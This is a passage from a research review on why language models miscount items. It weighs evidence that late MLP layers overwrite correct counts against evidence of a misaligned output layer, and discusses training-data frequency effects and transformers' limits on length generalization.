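Subtracting the average row from the output layer's ten digit rows leaves nine independent directions that distinguish the digits. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared these with 32 learned directions through which number information affected a model's answers. The 32 directions overlapped with all nine, much more than chance would predict. This is evidence against the idea that the output layer can't read numbers in general. It doesn't rule out a count that the output layer can't read, because the method selects directions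 for their effect on the answer and would miss information the model doesn't use.

The output layer can also read values that don't lie along a straight line. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a small transformer that had learned to multiply and found that its final hidden states placed the digits on two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. No single direction holds the digit, but the output layer uses several together to select it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), which studies models that count objects in images, compares a probe for the true count with a probe for the model's own answer, which avoids assuming a shape for the output rows.

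Researchers could compare the average final hidden states for three and four items and measure how much the difference raises the score of "4" over "3". Doing this separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong would test the readout account far more directly than an angle averaged over rows. The logit lens results of Ait Hou and colleagues suggest that the angle is not the main obstacle in every model. In two Qwen 2.5 models and Gemma 2 27B, the output rows favoured the correct digit in the middle layers of runs that ended in a wrong answer, so those rows could read the count before later layers changed the scores.

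## How late layers replace a correct count with a wrong one

The vector that a late MLP or attention head adds to the residual stream can favour an answer the model often gives, such as "8". The model may then output that answer instead of the correct one, even though a probe can still read the correct count.

Suppose h is the hidden state before a late MLP, m is the vector the MLP adds, and r and w are the output layer's rows for the right and the wrong number. Ignoring rescaling, the right number's lead after the MLP is

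lead = (r − w) · h + (r − w) · m

Suppose that after a list of ten items, the score for "10" is 1.5 higher than the score for "8" before the MLP adds its contribution. If the MLP adds 0.5 to the score for "10" and 3 to the score for "8", it shifts the difference by 2.5 and "8" wins by 1.0. The MLP causes this error by raising the score for "8" more than the score for "10", without suppressing the right answer.

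A fixed push like this does most harm at large counts, where crowding leaves the right number only a small lead.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, split the lead in a similar way for factual questions, into a part that comes from the average hidden state over many prompts and a part specific to the prompt. A common word can start ahead on the first part alone. But when they removed the direction linked to word frequency, the winning token sometimes changed and the right answer rarely appeared, so a bias toward common words explains only some of these errors.

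Attention heads can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, though the counting studies mostly attribute this to MLPs. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) studied models that had seen examples with false labels. It found that in GPT-J, an older open model, zeroing only the late attention heads helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely, while zeroing only the MLPs helped much less.

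### Ten apples in two small Llamas

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh looked for late layers pushing the output toward a wrong count in five small open models. Venkatesh asked each model how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, and told it to reply with only the integer. Each "apple" was a single token. Venkatesh also tried separating the words with commas instead of spaces, and using lists of ten different words.

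| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Ten different words, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each entry comes from a single prompt. Venkatesh got the same answer in all ten runs of each prompt, but the repetition adds no evidence because the models always output the most likely token. The "10" for Qwen2.5-1.5B with commas is doubtful because, according to an appendix to the paper, no separator corrected this model.

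To find where the "8" came from, Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after each attention step and MLP, looking only at the numbers from 1 to 19. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the highest-scoring number was 5 before layer 11, 3 before layer 12 and 12 before layer 13. It was still 12 after the attention step of layer 14, but that layer's MLP changed it to 8, where it stayed until the output. The right answer, "10", was among the five highest-scoring tokens from that point on but never ranked first.

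Before layer 14, the leading number was 12 for lists of seven, eight, nine, ten, twelve and fifteen apples, so it didn't vary with the count. For most of these lists, layer 14 replaced one default number with another. It displaced the right answer only for twelve apples, where the earlier layers were right by coincidence. These results don't support Venkatesh's conclusion that the MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count.

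Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, is a better example. "14" led after the MLP of layer 22, the correct "10" overtook it in layer 24, and "14" led again after the MLP of layer 26. The number that led before layer 26 rose with the count, from 6 for seven apples to 8 for nine and 10 for ten, but stayed at 10 for eleven and twelve. The earlier layers seem to have had a rough estimate, which the late MLP replaced with a worse one.

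In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the "8" became stable at layer 24 of 28. In all three failing models, the last change to the wrong answer came at 86% to 93% of the network's depth. Venkatesh couldn't follow the right answer through the Qwen model's layers because its tokenizer splits "10" into two digits.

### What happens without the layer

If a late MLP hides a correct count, removing its contribution should make the right answer appear. To test this, Venkatesh set the output of layer 14's MLP to zero in the smaller Llama model. In the larger one, Venkatesh either set the output of layer 26's MLP to zero or replaced it with that MLP's average output on lists of different words.

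| Apples | 1B, unchanged | 1B, zeroed | 3B, zeroed | 3B, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the MLP corrected none of the wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. The model still answered 8 for nine to eleven apples, so other layers must also have pushed it towards 8. For longer lists, its answer changed from 8 to another wrong number.

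The averaged version of Llama-3.2-3B did much better. It was right for eight, nine and eleven apples and off by one for the rest. This model answers "11" to a list of ten different words, so the substituted output may have biased its answers toward "11". But the same vector went into every run, so it can't explain why the answers rise from 8 to 14 as the list gets longer. This result is the study's best evidence for overwriting, though it also suggests that the overwritten count was only approximately right.

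In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect of layer 26's MLP depended on the prompt's format. When spaces separated the words, the MLP raised the score of "14" relative to "10" by 1.75. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it lowered that relative score by 2.1 to 4.1, and the model answered correctly. The model also answered correctly when the question was reworded as "How many times does the word "apple" appear", even though the MLP still raised the relative score of "14" by 1.06. Venkatesh therefore places the trigger in earlier layers. The MLP decides the answer only when the rest of the network gives "10" too small a lead.

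### Thirteen prompts and one token per apple

The claim that the count was correct all along rests on linear probes. In Llama-3.2-1B, they predicted the count with an R² above 0.99 after every layer. Venkatesh trained each probe on just 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15. Count and position rose together, so these probes too could have relied on prompt length instead of the count. The embedding of the last token, which is the same in all 13 prompts, gave an R² of −0.17. This result does very little to rule out prompt length, because information about position reaches this token only through attention.

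Another reason for doubt is that the probes read the count less precisely in the models that correctly answered "10" than in one that answered "8". At the final layer, R² was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B, which both counted correctly. For lengths from 3 to 15, an R² of 0.84 means a typical error of about 1.5 items, whereas 0.99 means an error of less than 0.4. The probes may therefore have been reading something that had little to do with the answer.

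### Letter counts that fade before the last layers

Position is less of a problem in the letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues, because the probes had to work on new words of varying length. The researchers gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", with answers of 1, 2 and 3 equally common. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", which would also score 33%, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Versions trained to follow instructions mostly answered "1" or "2" and scored about 40%. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better than those with 2 or 3 billion.

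In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the letter count were more than 90% accurate at individual tokens in the early layers and more than 80% accurate at the last token of the word. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, their accuracy stayed below 80%. Some of the information was therefore lost before the late layers could suppress it. If a probe is correct 75% of the time at the answer position, a linear output layer that decoded the count equally well would still get a quarter of the answers wrong. Late suppression can explain at most the rest of the fall in accuracy, from about 75% to about 33%.

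The researchers also looked for attention heads that carry the count from the word to the answer position. Patching whole attention layers restored less than 5% of the preference for the right answer, in scattered places, and no head had a pattern they could interpret. The information seems to arrive in small pieces from many heads, which may be why some of it gets lost.

To measure suppression, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track a gap in probability:

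gap = P(answer the model gives) − P(right answer)

They attribute any growth in this gap to the component where it occurs. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention added 9, and its MLP added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last layer's MLP added about 7.5 points and its attention added only 0.2.

These averages come from about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, and on a wrong answer the gap must end above zero. The gap can grow without any layer lowering the probability of the right answer. Suppose the lens gives "1", "2" and "3" a probability of 0.01 each in a middle layer, and the final layer gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. For a word with two p's, the gap has grown from zero to 0.3, even though the probability of "2" has risen twentyfold and "2" never led. The measure can't distinguish this case from one where the last layers pushed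 down a correct answer.

A patching result gives the suppression claim some independent support. When the researchers copied the output of one late attention head from a run with the right answer, the preference for that answer fell by 10% to 15% on their restoration scale. But readings of the residual stream can suggest suppression that later tests do not confirm. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a case in which such readings led researchers to suspect that MLPs in layers 28 to 35 were lowering the right answer's score. When they patched the MLPs one at a time, none had the large negative effect they expected.

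### A fixed habit or an amplifier

A late layer that favours the wrong answer may be adding a bias of its own, or it may be strengthening whichever answer already leads, in which case the error began earlier. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, distinguish these cases for a related error, where a model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation and does the rest correctly.

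Researchers measured how much each late MLP added to the written sign's lead over the other sign, separately for pluses and minuses. A layer with a fixed bias favours minus in both groups, while an amplifier favours whichever sign the model writes. In Qwen-2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 favoured minus even where the model correctly wrote plus, and layer 77 usually kept those answers correct by favouring plus. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 was an amplifier.

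The same comparison would help with letter counting. If the last MLP of Qwen2.5-3B raises the score of "1" by the same amount for words with one, two and three p's, it adds a fixed bias toward "1". If it raises the score only where "1" already leads, researchers should look for the fault in earlier layers. Datta and colleagues could not make this comparison from their suppression figures, which cover only wrong answers.

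### Each model has its own wrong numbers

A habit learned in training should differ between models, and tests by Ait Hou and colleagues show that this one does. The table gives accuracy on lists of common English words, with 20 lists per length.

| Items | Qwen 2.5-32B | Gemma 2-27B | OLMo 2-32B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 75% |
| 9 | 65% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 15% |
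| 11 | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's errors went in both directions. It tended to answer "12" for eleven items and "14" for fifteen, so a bias toward one fixed number can't explain them. Llama's wrong answers were too low 99% of the time. The models' errors differed enough that a classifier given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models could identify the model with 93% accuracy, compared with 14% by chance.

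On common words, Gemma 27B's errors only weakly resemble Qwen's, although Ait Hou and colleagues describe both models as making the same mistake, which is to answer with a lower even number when the list length is odd. Gemma 27B did well on lists of ten but got only 10% of lists of twelve right and none of fourteen, and nearly all its errors were too low. A habit of answering "10" fits these figures better than a preference for even numbers. The smaller Gemma 9B also gave the same number for longer lists, so it got some odd lengths right by accident.

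These patterns were fairly stable. For Qwen and Gemma 27B, the drop at odd lengths persisted across three rewordings of the question, and also when the prompt asked for the number of arguments to pass to a software tool.

The content of the list mattered more. All seven models counted random strings such as "7nyh5" better than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the strings took about four times as many tokens. Splitting items into more tokens evidently didn't make them harder to count. The result also rules out a late push that depends only on the true count, because such a push would reduce accuracy equally for both kinds of list. Random strings may give the right number a larger lead over other numbers, perhaps because the strings are easier to tell apart, or they may trigger the late push less often. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

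The probes that recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of wrong answers may have been detecting prompt length. In a side experiment, the researchers put about 760 tokens of filler before the question for Qwen 2.5-32B. Accuracy fell from 100% to 90% for five items and from 5% to zero for thirteen, so the model's answers barely depended on prompt length. Running the existing probe on these padded prompts would show whether its output does.

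### A repair that helps Qwen but hardly helps Gemma

Ait Hou and colleagues tried to undo the late push directly. They measured how much each late layer contributed to the right digit's lead over the wrong one and found that most of the harmful part came from MLPs. They then multiplied one MLP's output by −0.5, which reverses the push and halves its size.

For Qwen 2.5-32B, the best layer corrected six of the first eight failures the researchers examined. In a similar trial with Gemma 27B, the estimated success rate was about 69%. Picking the best of many layers on so few cases inflates the result, so they repeated the test on every failure at lengths 11, 13 and 15. In each of 20 runs, they chose the layer using a random half of the failures and scored it on the other half.

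| Model | Failures | Corrected in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 102 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 103 | 25% |
| Gemma 2-27B | 112 | 5.5% |

The late MLPs play some causal role in Qwen's errors, but reversing the one whose reversal helps most still leaves at least three quarters of them. In the 64-layer Qwen model, different analyses singled out different layers, including 49, 52 and 62, which suggests that several layers contribute to the errors.

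The researchers couldn't predict which models the repair would help. They had expected it to help models whose wrong answers cluster on neighbouring numbers. On that basis they would have predicted almost no effect on Mistral-Small-24B, but the repair corrected 28% of that model's failures.

When the researchers applied the reversal to both right and wrong answers from Qwen 2.5-32B, it corrected 84 and spoiled 182. Varying the strength of one late MLP raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%. Steering with average hidden states corrected between 28% (in Gemma) and 43% of failures at odd lengths, but it cut Gemma's accuracy on lists it had previously counted correctly from 100% to 35%. If an MLP had simply been obscuring a correct count, weakening it should have helped odd and even lengths alike. These interventions mostly changed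 which numbers the model tended to give.

Sign errors show the same trade-off and the same differences between models. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a single direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B, which flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in new integration problems but also spoiled answers where minus was right. The same subtraction changed almost nothing in Phi-4, where late layers also wrote the sign. About 15 layers contributed to it, and the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits, far more than one subtraction could overcome.

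Asking the models to list the items before answering worked much better than any of these edits. Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 27B then scored 98% to 100% at odd and even lengths, and OLMo 2-32B scored 97% and 100%. The late layers' weights hadn't changed, so their tendency to produce wrong counts must depend on the input. The written list may have given the right number enough support to outweigh that tendency. It may also have let the models form an exact count that they lacked when they answered directly.

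### Overwriting or a misaligned output layer

Late overwriting and a misaligned output layer can produce the same wrong answer while the same count remains readable inside the network. The two explanations imply different activity earlier in the network and different results when researchers intervene.

| Test | Late overwriting | Misaligned output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens in the middle layers | The right number leads, whatever the count | The right number rarely leads |
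| Changing the count before the late layers | Digit scores shift, even if the habitual answer still wins | Digit scores barely shift |
| Removing the late push | The right answer appears | Another wrong answer appears |
| Retraining the digit rows | Can help if the final hidden state still holds the count | Helps |

The last test doesn't separate the two explanations. Garcia retrained the output matrix's rows for digits, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy when its answers were restricted to digits. The new rows could have done this either by correcting for a bias introduced in the late layers or by reading a direction that the original rows barely used.

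The logit lens is more informative. In Garcia's animal-counting prompts, the share of cases in which the correct number ranked first peaked at 41.6% and was still 38.6% at the final layer. Late layers therefore had no correct answer to overwrite in most prompts, which fits a misaligned output layer better than overwriting. In the failures that Ait Hou and colleagues sampled, however, the correct digit ranked first in the middle layers, which favours overwriting.

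A correct number in the lead is good evidence of a correct count only if the leading number changes with the count, as the constant "12" in Llama-3.2-1B shows. For a list of eleven, the correct second digit is "1", the same as the first, so a middle layer could favour it by repeating what the model has just written. Similarly, *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports that when a model judged where a line would hit, the correct "1" reached a probability of 0.40 to 0.50 in the middle layers before "5" replaced it. The correct digit was always "1", so the middle layers might have favoured it for reasons unrelated to the line's position.

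*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to a full demonstration, though not for counting. Liu gave Llama-3.2-1B eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" nearly 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. Copying activations at five layers from a matched prompt with balanced labels recovered 89% of the difference between the two prompts, which shows that the labels changed the answer through those layers. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model had first worked out the right answer. Every description was of a dog, and accuracy also fell from nearly 100% to 49% with balanced labels, so the middle layers may have favoured "dog" regardless of the description.

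Readings at the last layer can be wrong if they normalise the final hidden state, because common software returns that state already normalised. Ruscio and Thompson, who had normalised it twice in an earlier version of their work, found that doing so cut agreement with the model's real top token from at least 96% to between 16% and 88%, depending on the model.

Their study also suggests a sharper experiment. They took two phrasings of the same question, one that a model answered correctly and one that it didn't, and copied late MLP outputs from the first run into the second. This often transferred support for the right answer. The same method could be applied to Llama-3.2-3B, which counts ten apples correctly when the list is separated by commas but not when it is separated by spaces. Researchers could copy layer 26's MLP output from a comma-separated list of nine into a space-separated list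 of ten. An answer of "10" would mean that the copy had removed a habit that was overriding the model's own count. An answer of "9" would mean that the MLP supplies the number, so on failing prompts it adds a wrong count rather than suppressing a right one.

The two faults can also combine. If the digit rows are nearly perpendicular to the count, the right digit might lead by only 0.03, as in the earlier calculation for Qwen3-8B. A late layer could then change the answer by shifting the scores towards another digit by slightly more than 0.03. Either removing that shift or enlarging the lead would correct the answer, so repairing one fault wouldn't show that the other was absent.

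## What training data and training itself explain

Training sets every weight in a network, including those of the late MLPs that favour a habitual answer and those of the output rows that barely respond to the count. Saying that a model miscounts because of its training is therefore almost always true, but it can mean three different things:

- *Scarcity.* The training text contains too few examples in which a number gives the total of the items on the page.
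- *Number frequency.* The text contains some numbers far more often than others, so the model favours common numbers as answers.
- *Learnability.* The network could represent a correct method, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, doesn't find it.

These claims imply different fixes. More counting examples should solve scarcity, and a more even spread of answers should correct a frequency bias. If the problem is learnability, the network may keep failing until someone changes what it is trained to predict.

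### Common numbers as answers

The first evidence on number frequency came from arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues studied three open GPT models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. They then compared accuracy for the most common tenth of first numbers with accuracy for the rarest tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the common numbers than for the rare ones. For addition, it got 88.2% right, and the gap was 16.8 points.

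Frequency may not cause the gap in accuracy. Common numbers below 100 tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, and Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the models had seen them often. The gap also disappeared when GPT-J-6B converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After 16 examples, it was 100% accurate on both common and rare numbers.

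In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the words or characters in lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists of each length. They also estimated each number's frequency from a large sample of web text. Since larger numbers are also rarer, they used rank correlations to compare how closely accuracy followed size and frequency.

| Model and items | Correlation with size | Correlation with frequency |
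|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, words | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5, characters | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, characters | 0.76 | 0.88 |

A second test held list length nearly constant. The researchers picked numbers that were at least twice as common as their neighbours and compared accuracy on lists of those lengths with accuracy on lists one or two items longer or shorter. Both models did much better when the right answer was the common number. In one example, GPT-4 answered "30" for 30 letters and also for 29.

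That example suggests a reason to be careful with the result. A model that answers "30" whenever it is unsure will do well on lists of 30 and badly on lists of 29, without counting either more precisely. McCoy and colleagues describe such errors as a trade-off between what the input indicates and what is likely as text:

support for n = (how well n fits the input) × (how common n is)

Suppose 30 is twice as common as 29 in the training data, and that for a list of 29 items the network's imprecise count gives 29 a weight of 0.4 and 30 a weight of 0.3. Doubling the weight for 30 to reflect its frequency raises it to 0.6, so the network answers "30". With a more precise count, giving weights of 0.9 and 0.05, the same doubling raises the weight for 30 only to 0.1, and the network answers "29". A frequency bias can therefore decide the answer only if the count is already uncertain or reaches the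 output layer weakly. The bias is a better explanation of which wrong number the model gives than of why the model is wrong.

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason in writing. o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher still ranged from 47% when the answer was improbable text to 92% when it was probable. The researchers left out tasks with many test cases because o1 was expensive to run, and they did not report results on counting.

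### Tests on newer models

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, looked for the effect in single digits. Under Benford's law, numbers in many natural collections begin with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. The digits in the training text of the OLMo 2 models followed this pattern closely. The researchers then built arithmetic tests whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often, but six open models still produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's incorrect answers, the first wrong digit was skewed even more strongly towards small values.

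They traced the preference to MLP neurons in late layers, and found a correlation of 0.949 between the neurons' overall digit preferences and digit frequencies in the training text. Any two quantities that fall steadily from 1 to 9 will correlate strongly, so the high figure is not strong evidence of a link. A more informative test was to switch off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured "1", which cut the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers to one task from 21.6% to 10.7%. The bias is real, but removing part of it barely affected accuracy, which never changed by more than 1.5 points in either direction across four models and four tasks. Shao and colleagues also say that only controlled changes to the training data could show that digit frequencies caused the bias.

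In the best-documented counting error, Qwen 2.5-32B was given eleven items, wrote "1" and then preferred "2" to a second "1". A preference for small digits doesn't fit this error, because it would favor a second "1". A preference for common whole numbers fits better, since 12 is probably more common than 11 in English text. It also fits the fixed "1" that Datta and colleagues saw in letter counting. But OLMo's most frequent wrong answers on lists of common words were 11, 8 and 9, which are unlikely to be the most common numbers in that range. Ait Hou and colleagues checked how often integers appeared in 50,000 documents from OLMo's training mix, and which integers appeared in the preferred and rejected answers used in its later training. Neither check explained the pattern.

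Later training can also change which numbers a model tends to pick. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, did not avoid multiples of ten when asked to pick a number. Versions trained to follow instructions almost never picked them from the range 1 to 100. Round numbers are common in text, so their frequency there can't explain this avoidance. Picking a number isn't counting, but the result means that how often numbers appear in the original training text may be a poor guide to which ones a finished chatbot will pick.

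The errors of the newest models look different. Dai and Fan found that on inputs longer than Gemini 3.7 Flash usually counts correctly, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The same error was common when the model had to write the number in words, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items. The model seems more likely to have tracked the last two digits correctly and lost a hundred than to have been pulled towards common numbers, which should turn 297 into 300.

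### Counting past the longest training example

It is hard to measure how rarely ordinary text states the total of a visible list. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes numbers in training text as sparse and skewed towards small and round values, but that doesn't establish how many of them are such totals. Too little exposure to the numbers themselves seems unlikely to be the problem, because Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, read numbers' values from their embeddings with near-perfect accuracy in a range of open models, once their probe allowed for wave-like patterns.

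Researchers can fully control how scarce a count is in the training data by training small networks from scratch and leaving some counts out. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained networks on sequences of up to 50 items and tested them on sequences of 51 to 100. The network had to give the count so far at each item. Every number had its own token, and the transformers had one, two or four layers.

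In the basic version, no transformer got any count above 50 right. Some were also trained to recite the numbers from 1 to 100, and they learned this perfectly, but it did not enable them to count past 50 items.

This test is a little unfair, because the networks had never given "51" as an answer in training. Chang and Bisk therefore put a starting number in front of the items. If it is 31, the first item counts as 32, the next as 33, and so on. This way, training covers every answer up to 100 without showing more than 50 items. In another task, the network gave only the remainder when the count was divided by ten. In a third, called selective counting, it kept a separate count for each of ten kinds of token. No kind appeared more than ten times, but the test sequences were longer than any in training.

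The researchers also varied how the transformers received information about position. The table shows accuracy beyond the training length for the best of five training runs.

| Network | Starting number | Remainder | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position information | 46.1% | 11.8% | 100% |
| Transformer, sine waves | 48.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, a learned vector per position | 51.9% | 100% | 100% |
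| Transformer, rotary | 98.9% | 11.8% | 52.5% |
| Transformer, one number per position | 83.8% | 12.1% | 98.2% |
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% | 94.5% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S4 | 100% | 100% | 72.9% |
| Mamba | 97.5% | 16.6% | 97.0% |
| RWKV-v6 | 93.8% | 12.8% | 100% |

The simple recurrent network and the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, have one layer here, and all the others have four. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and applies the same update at every step:

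hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the hidden state after token t, xₜ is that token's embedding, and σ is a nonlinear function. If the network learns an update that adds one, it can repeat that update for the fifty-first item. The newer designs S4, Mamba and RWKV drop or simplify σ so that they can train on all positions in parallel. Chang and Bisk suspect that this is why they did worse.

No position encoding worked for every task. Rotary encoding, which Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Selective counting requires a head to attend equally to every "a", wherever it occurs, and the rotation makes this hard. In the remainder task, all the items were identical, so a head without other position information averaged identical vectors and got the same result for any length.

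Rotary encoding's success with starting numbers was also fragile, as accuracy fell to 22.1% when networks trained on up to 50 items had to count to 200. Reporting the best run also makes some of the other results look better than the median run would. In the starting-number task, median accuracy was 26.6% for learned position vectors and 51.7% for Mamba.

All these networks trained on the same sequences, so scarce training data alone can't explain why an LSTM kept counting past 50 and most transformers did not. Many rules give the same counts up to 50 and different ones after that, and the architecture affects which rule a network learns. This tendency to favor some rules over others is called an inductive bias. In *What they do when in doubt* (2020), LSTM-based networks learned to count from a single training example.

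Transformers seem to need examples of each quantity, though not for every kind of object. When Chang and Bisk trained transformers to count b's up to 100 and a's only up to 50, networks with rotary encoding or no position information counted a's perfectly up to 100. A shortage of examples is therefore a plausible cause of errors on long lists. It is a less convincing explanation for errors on a list of a dozen words, because training text surely contains many lists of that length, though it is unclear how often it also gives their totals.

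### Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

Theorists have tried to predict which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and then solve on longer ones. One approach is to write the task as a program in a language limited to operations natural to a transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed such a language, RASP-L, which has no loops or branches. The paper conjectures that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a RASP-L program.

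The conjecture fitted experiments on a variety of tasks. Addition, parity and copying have no known RASP-L program in their usual form, and transformers trained on them usually fail on longer inputs. The researchers used the conjecture to get transformers trained from scratch to generalise strongly on addition and parity. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) also improved generalisation, by letting the network repeat its layers more often for harder problems. Generalisation on tasks like parity therefore depends on both the number of sequential steps and the training.

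C-RASP, a related language, makes more precise predictions. Each line of a program gives every position either a yes-or-no value or a count, as *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) explains. A program that checks whether a's outnumber b's needs three lines:

A(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold an a

B(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a b

answer(i) = yes if A(i) > B(i)

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves, under an idealised model of training, that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that can be solved by a program in which nothing depends on input length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the proof concerns a series of transformers trained on ever longer inputs, so it doesn't guarantee generalisation after training on any particular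 length.

The predictions have held up well on artificial tasks. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether a regular language, a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably on languages with such a program, but on the others accuracy collapsed soon after inputs exceeded the training length. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) reports the same split in earlier work, where the failures included tasks that contain parity and tasks that require recalling the most recently stored value.

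C-RASP has counting built in, but its programs output only yes or no. They can compare two counts of any size without outputting either one. A program that could output the exact count could also determine parity, which no C-RASP program can do. The theory therefore predicts that comparing counts will generalize to longer inputs but outputting them will not, which is consistent with the failure of Chang and Bisk's transformers to count past 50.

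C-RASP also helps explain the remainder task. Basic C-RASP has no program for checking whether a row of identical a's has an even length, but a version that can use each position's remainder has one. This matches the success of the sine-wave and learned position encodings, which let the network work out the answer from position. Position doesn't give the answer when the items are mixed with other text.

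These predictions apply to networks trained specifically on the task. Chatbots are trained on general text, and those that Xue and colleagues tested compared letter counts poorly when they answered directly, even though the three-line program solves the problem. A model may not learn a task, even an easy one, if ordinary training rarely requires it.

### When training misses a solution

The clearest example of a learnability failure comes from multiplication. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the product directly. With digits numbered from the right, starting at 0, each digit of the answer depends on a running total:

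sₖ = sum of all products aᵢ · bⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + carry from the previous digit

The last digit of tₖ is the answer's digit k, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, t₀ is 2 × 4 = 8, so the model writes 8. Then t₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1, and t₂ is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. For four-digit numbers, the middle digits are the hardest because they depend on many products.

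The researchers trained the same two-layer network in three ways, and also tried a deeper one.

| Training | Layers | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer only | 2 | about 1% |
| Problem and answer only | 12 | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Extra target for the running total | 2 | 99% |

In the step-removal run, the training examples at first included the written calculation. The researchers deleted eight tokens of it after each pass through the data until only the problem and the answer remained, so the finished network used no written steps. In the last run, which never included written steps, small linear readouts attached to two attention heads predicted tₖ as the network wrote each digit, and their errors counted towards the training loss.

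A shortage of layers can't explain the failure, since two layers were enough for a nearly perfect network and twelve didn't help without the extra guidance. In the successful network, heads in the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens. Heads in the second layer then collected the results needed for each answer digit.

A shortage of problems isn't a good explanation either. All the two-layer networks trained on the same 80,800 problems. A network with too few examples typically fits them and then fails on new ones, but the standard network got only about 1% of its own training problems right. It learned the outer digits quickly and then stopped improving. About 81% of its digits were correct, and training for 60 passes instead of 13 made no difference. The running total was also much harder to read from its hidden states than from those of the network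 trained with disappearing steps. The standard network failed to compute the running total, and retraining the output layer alone would probably not have fixed that.

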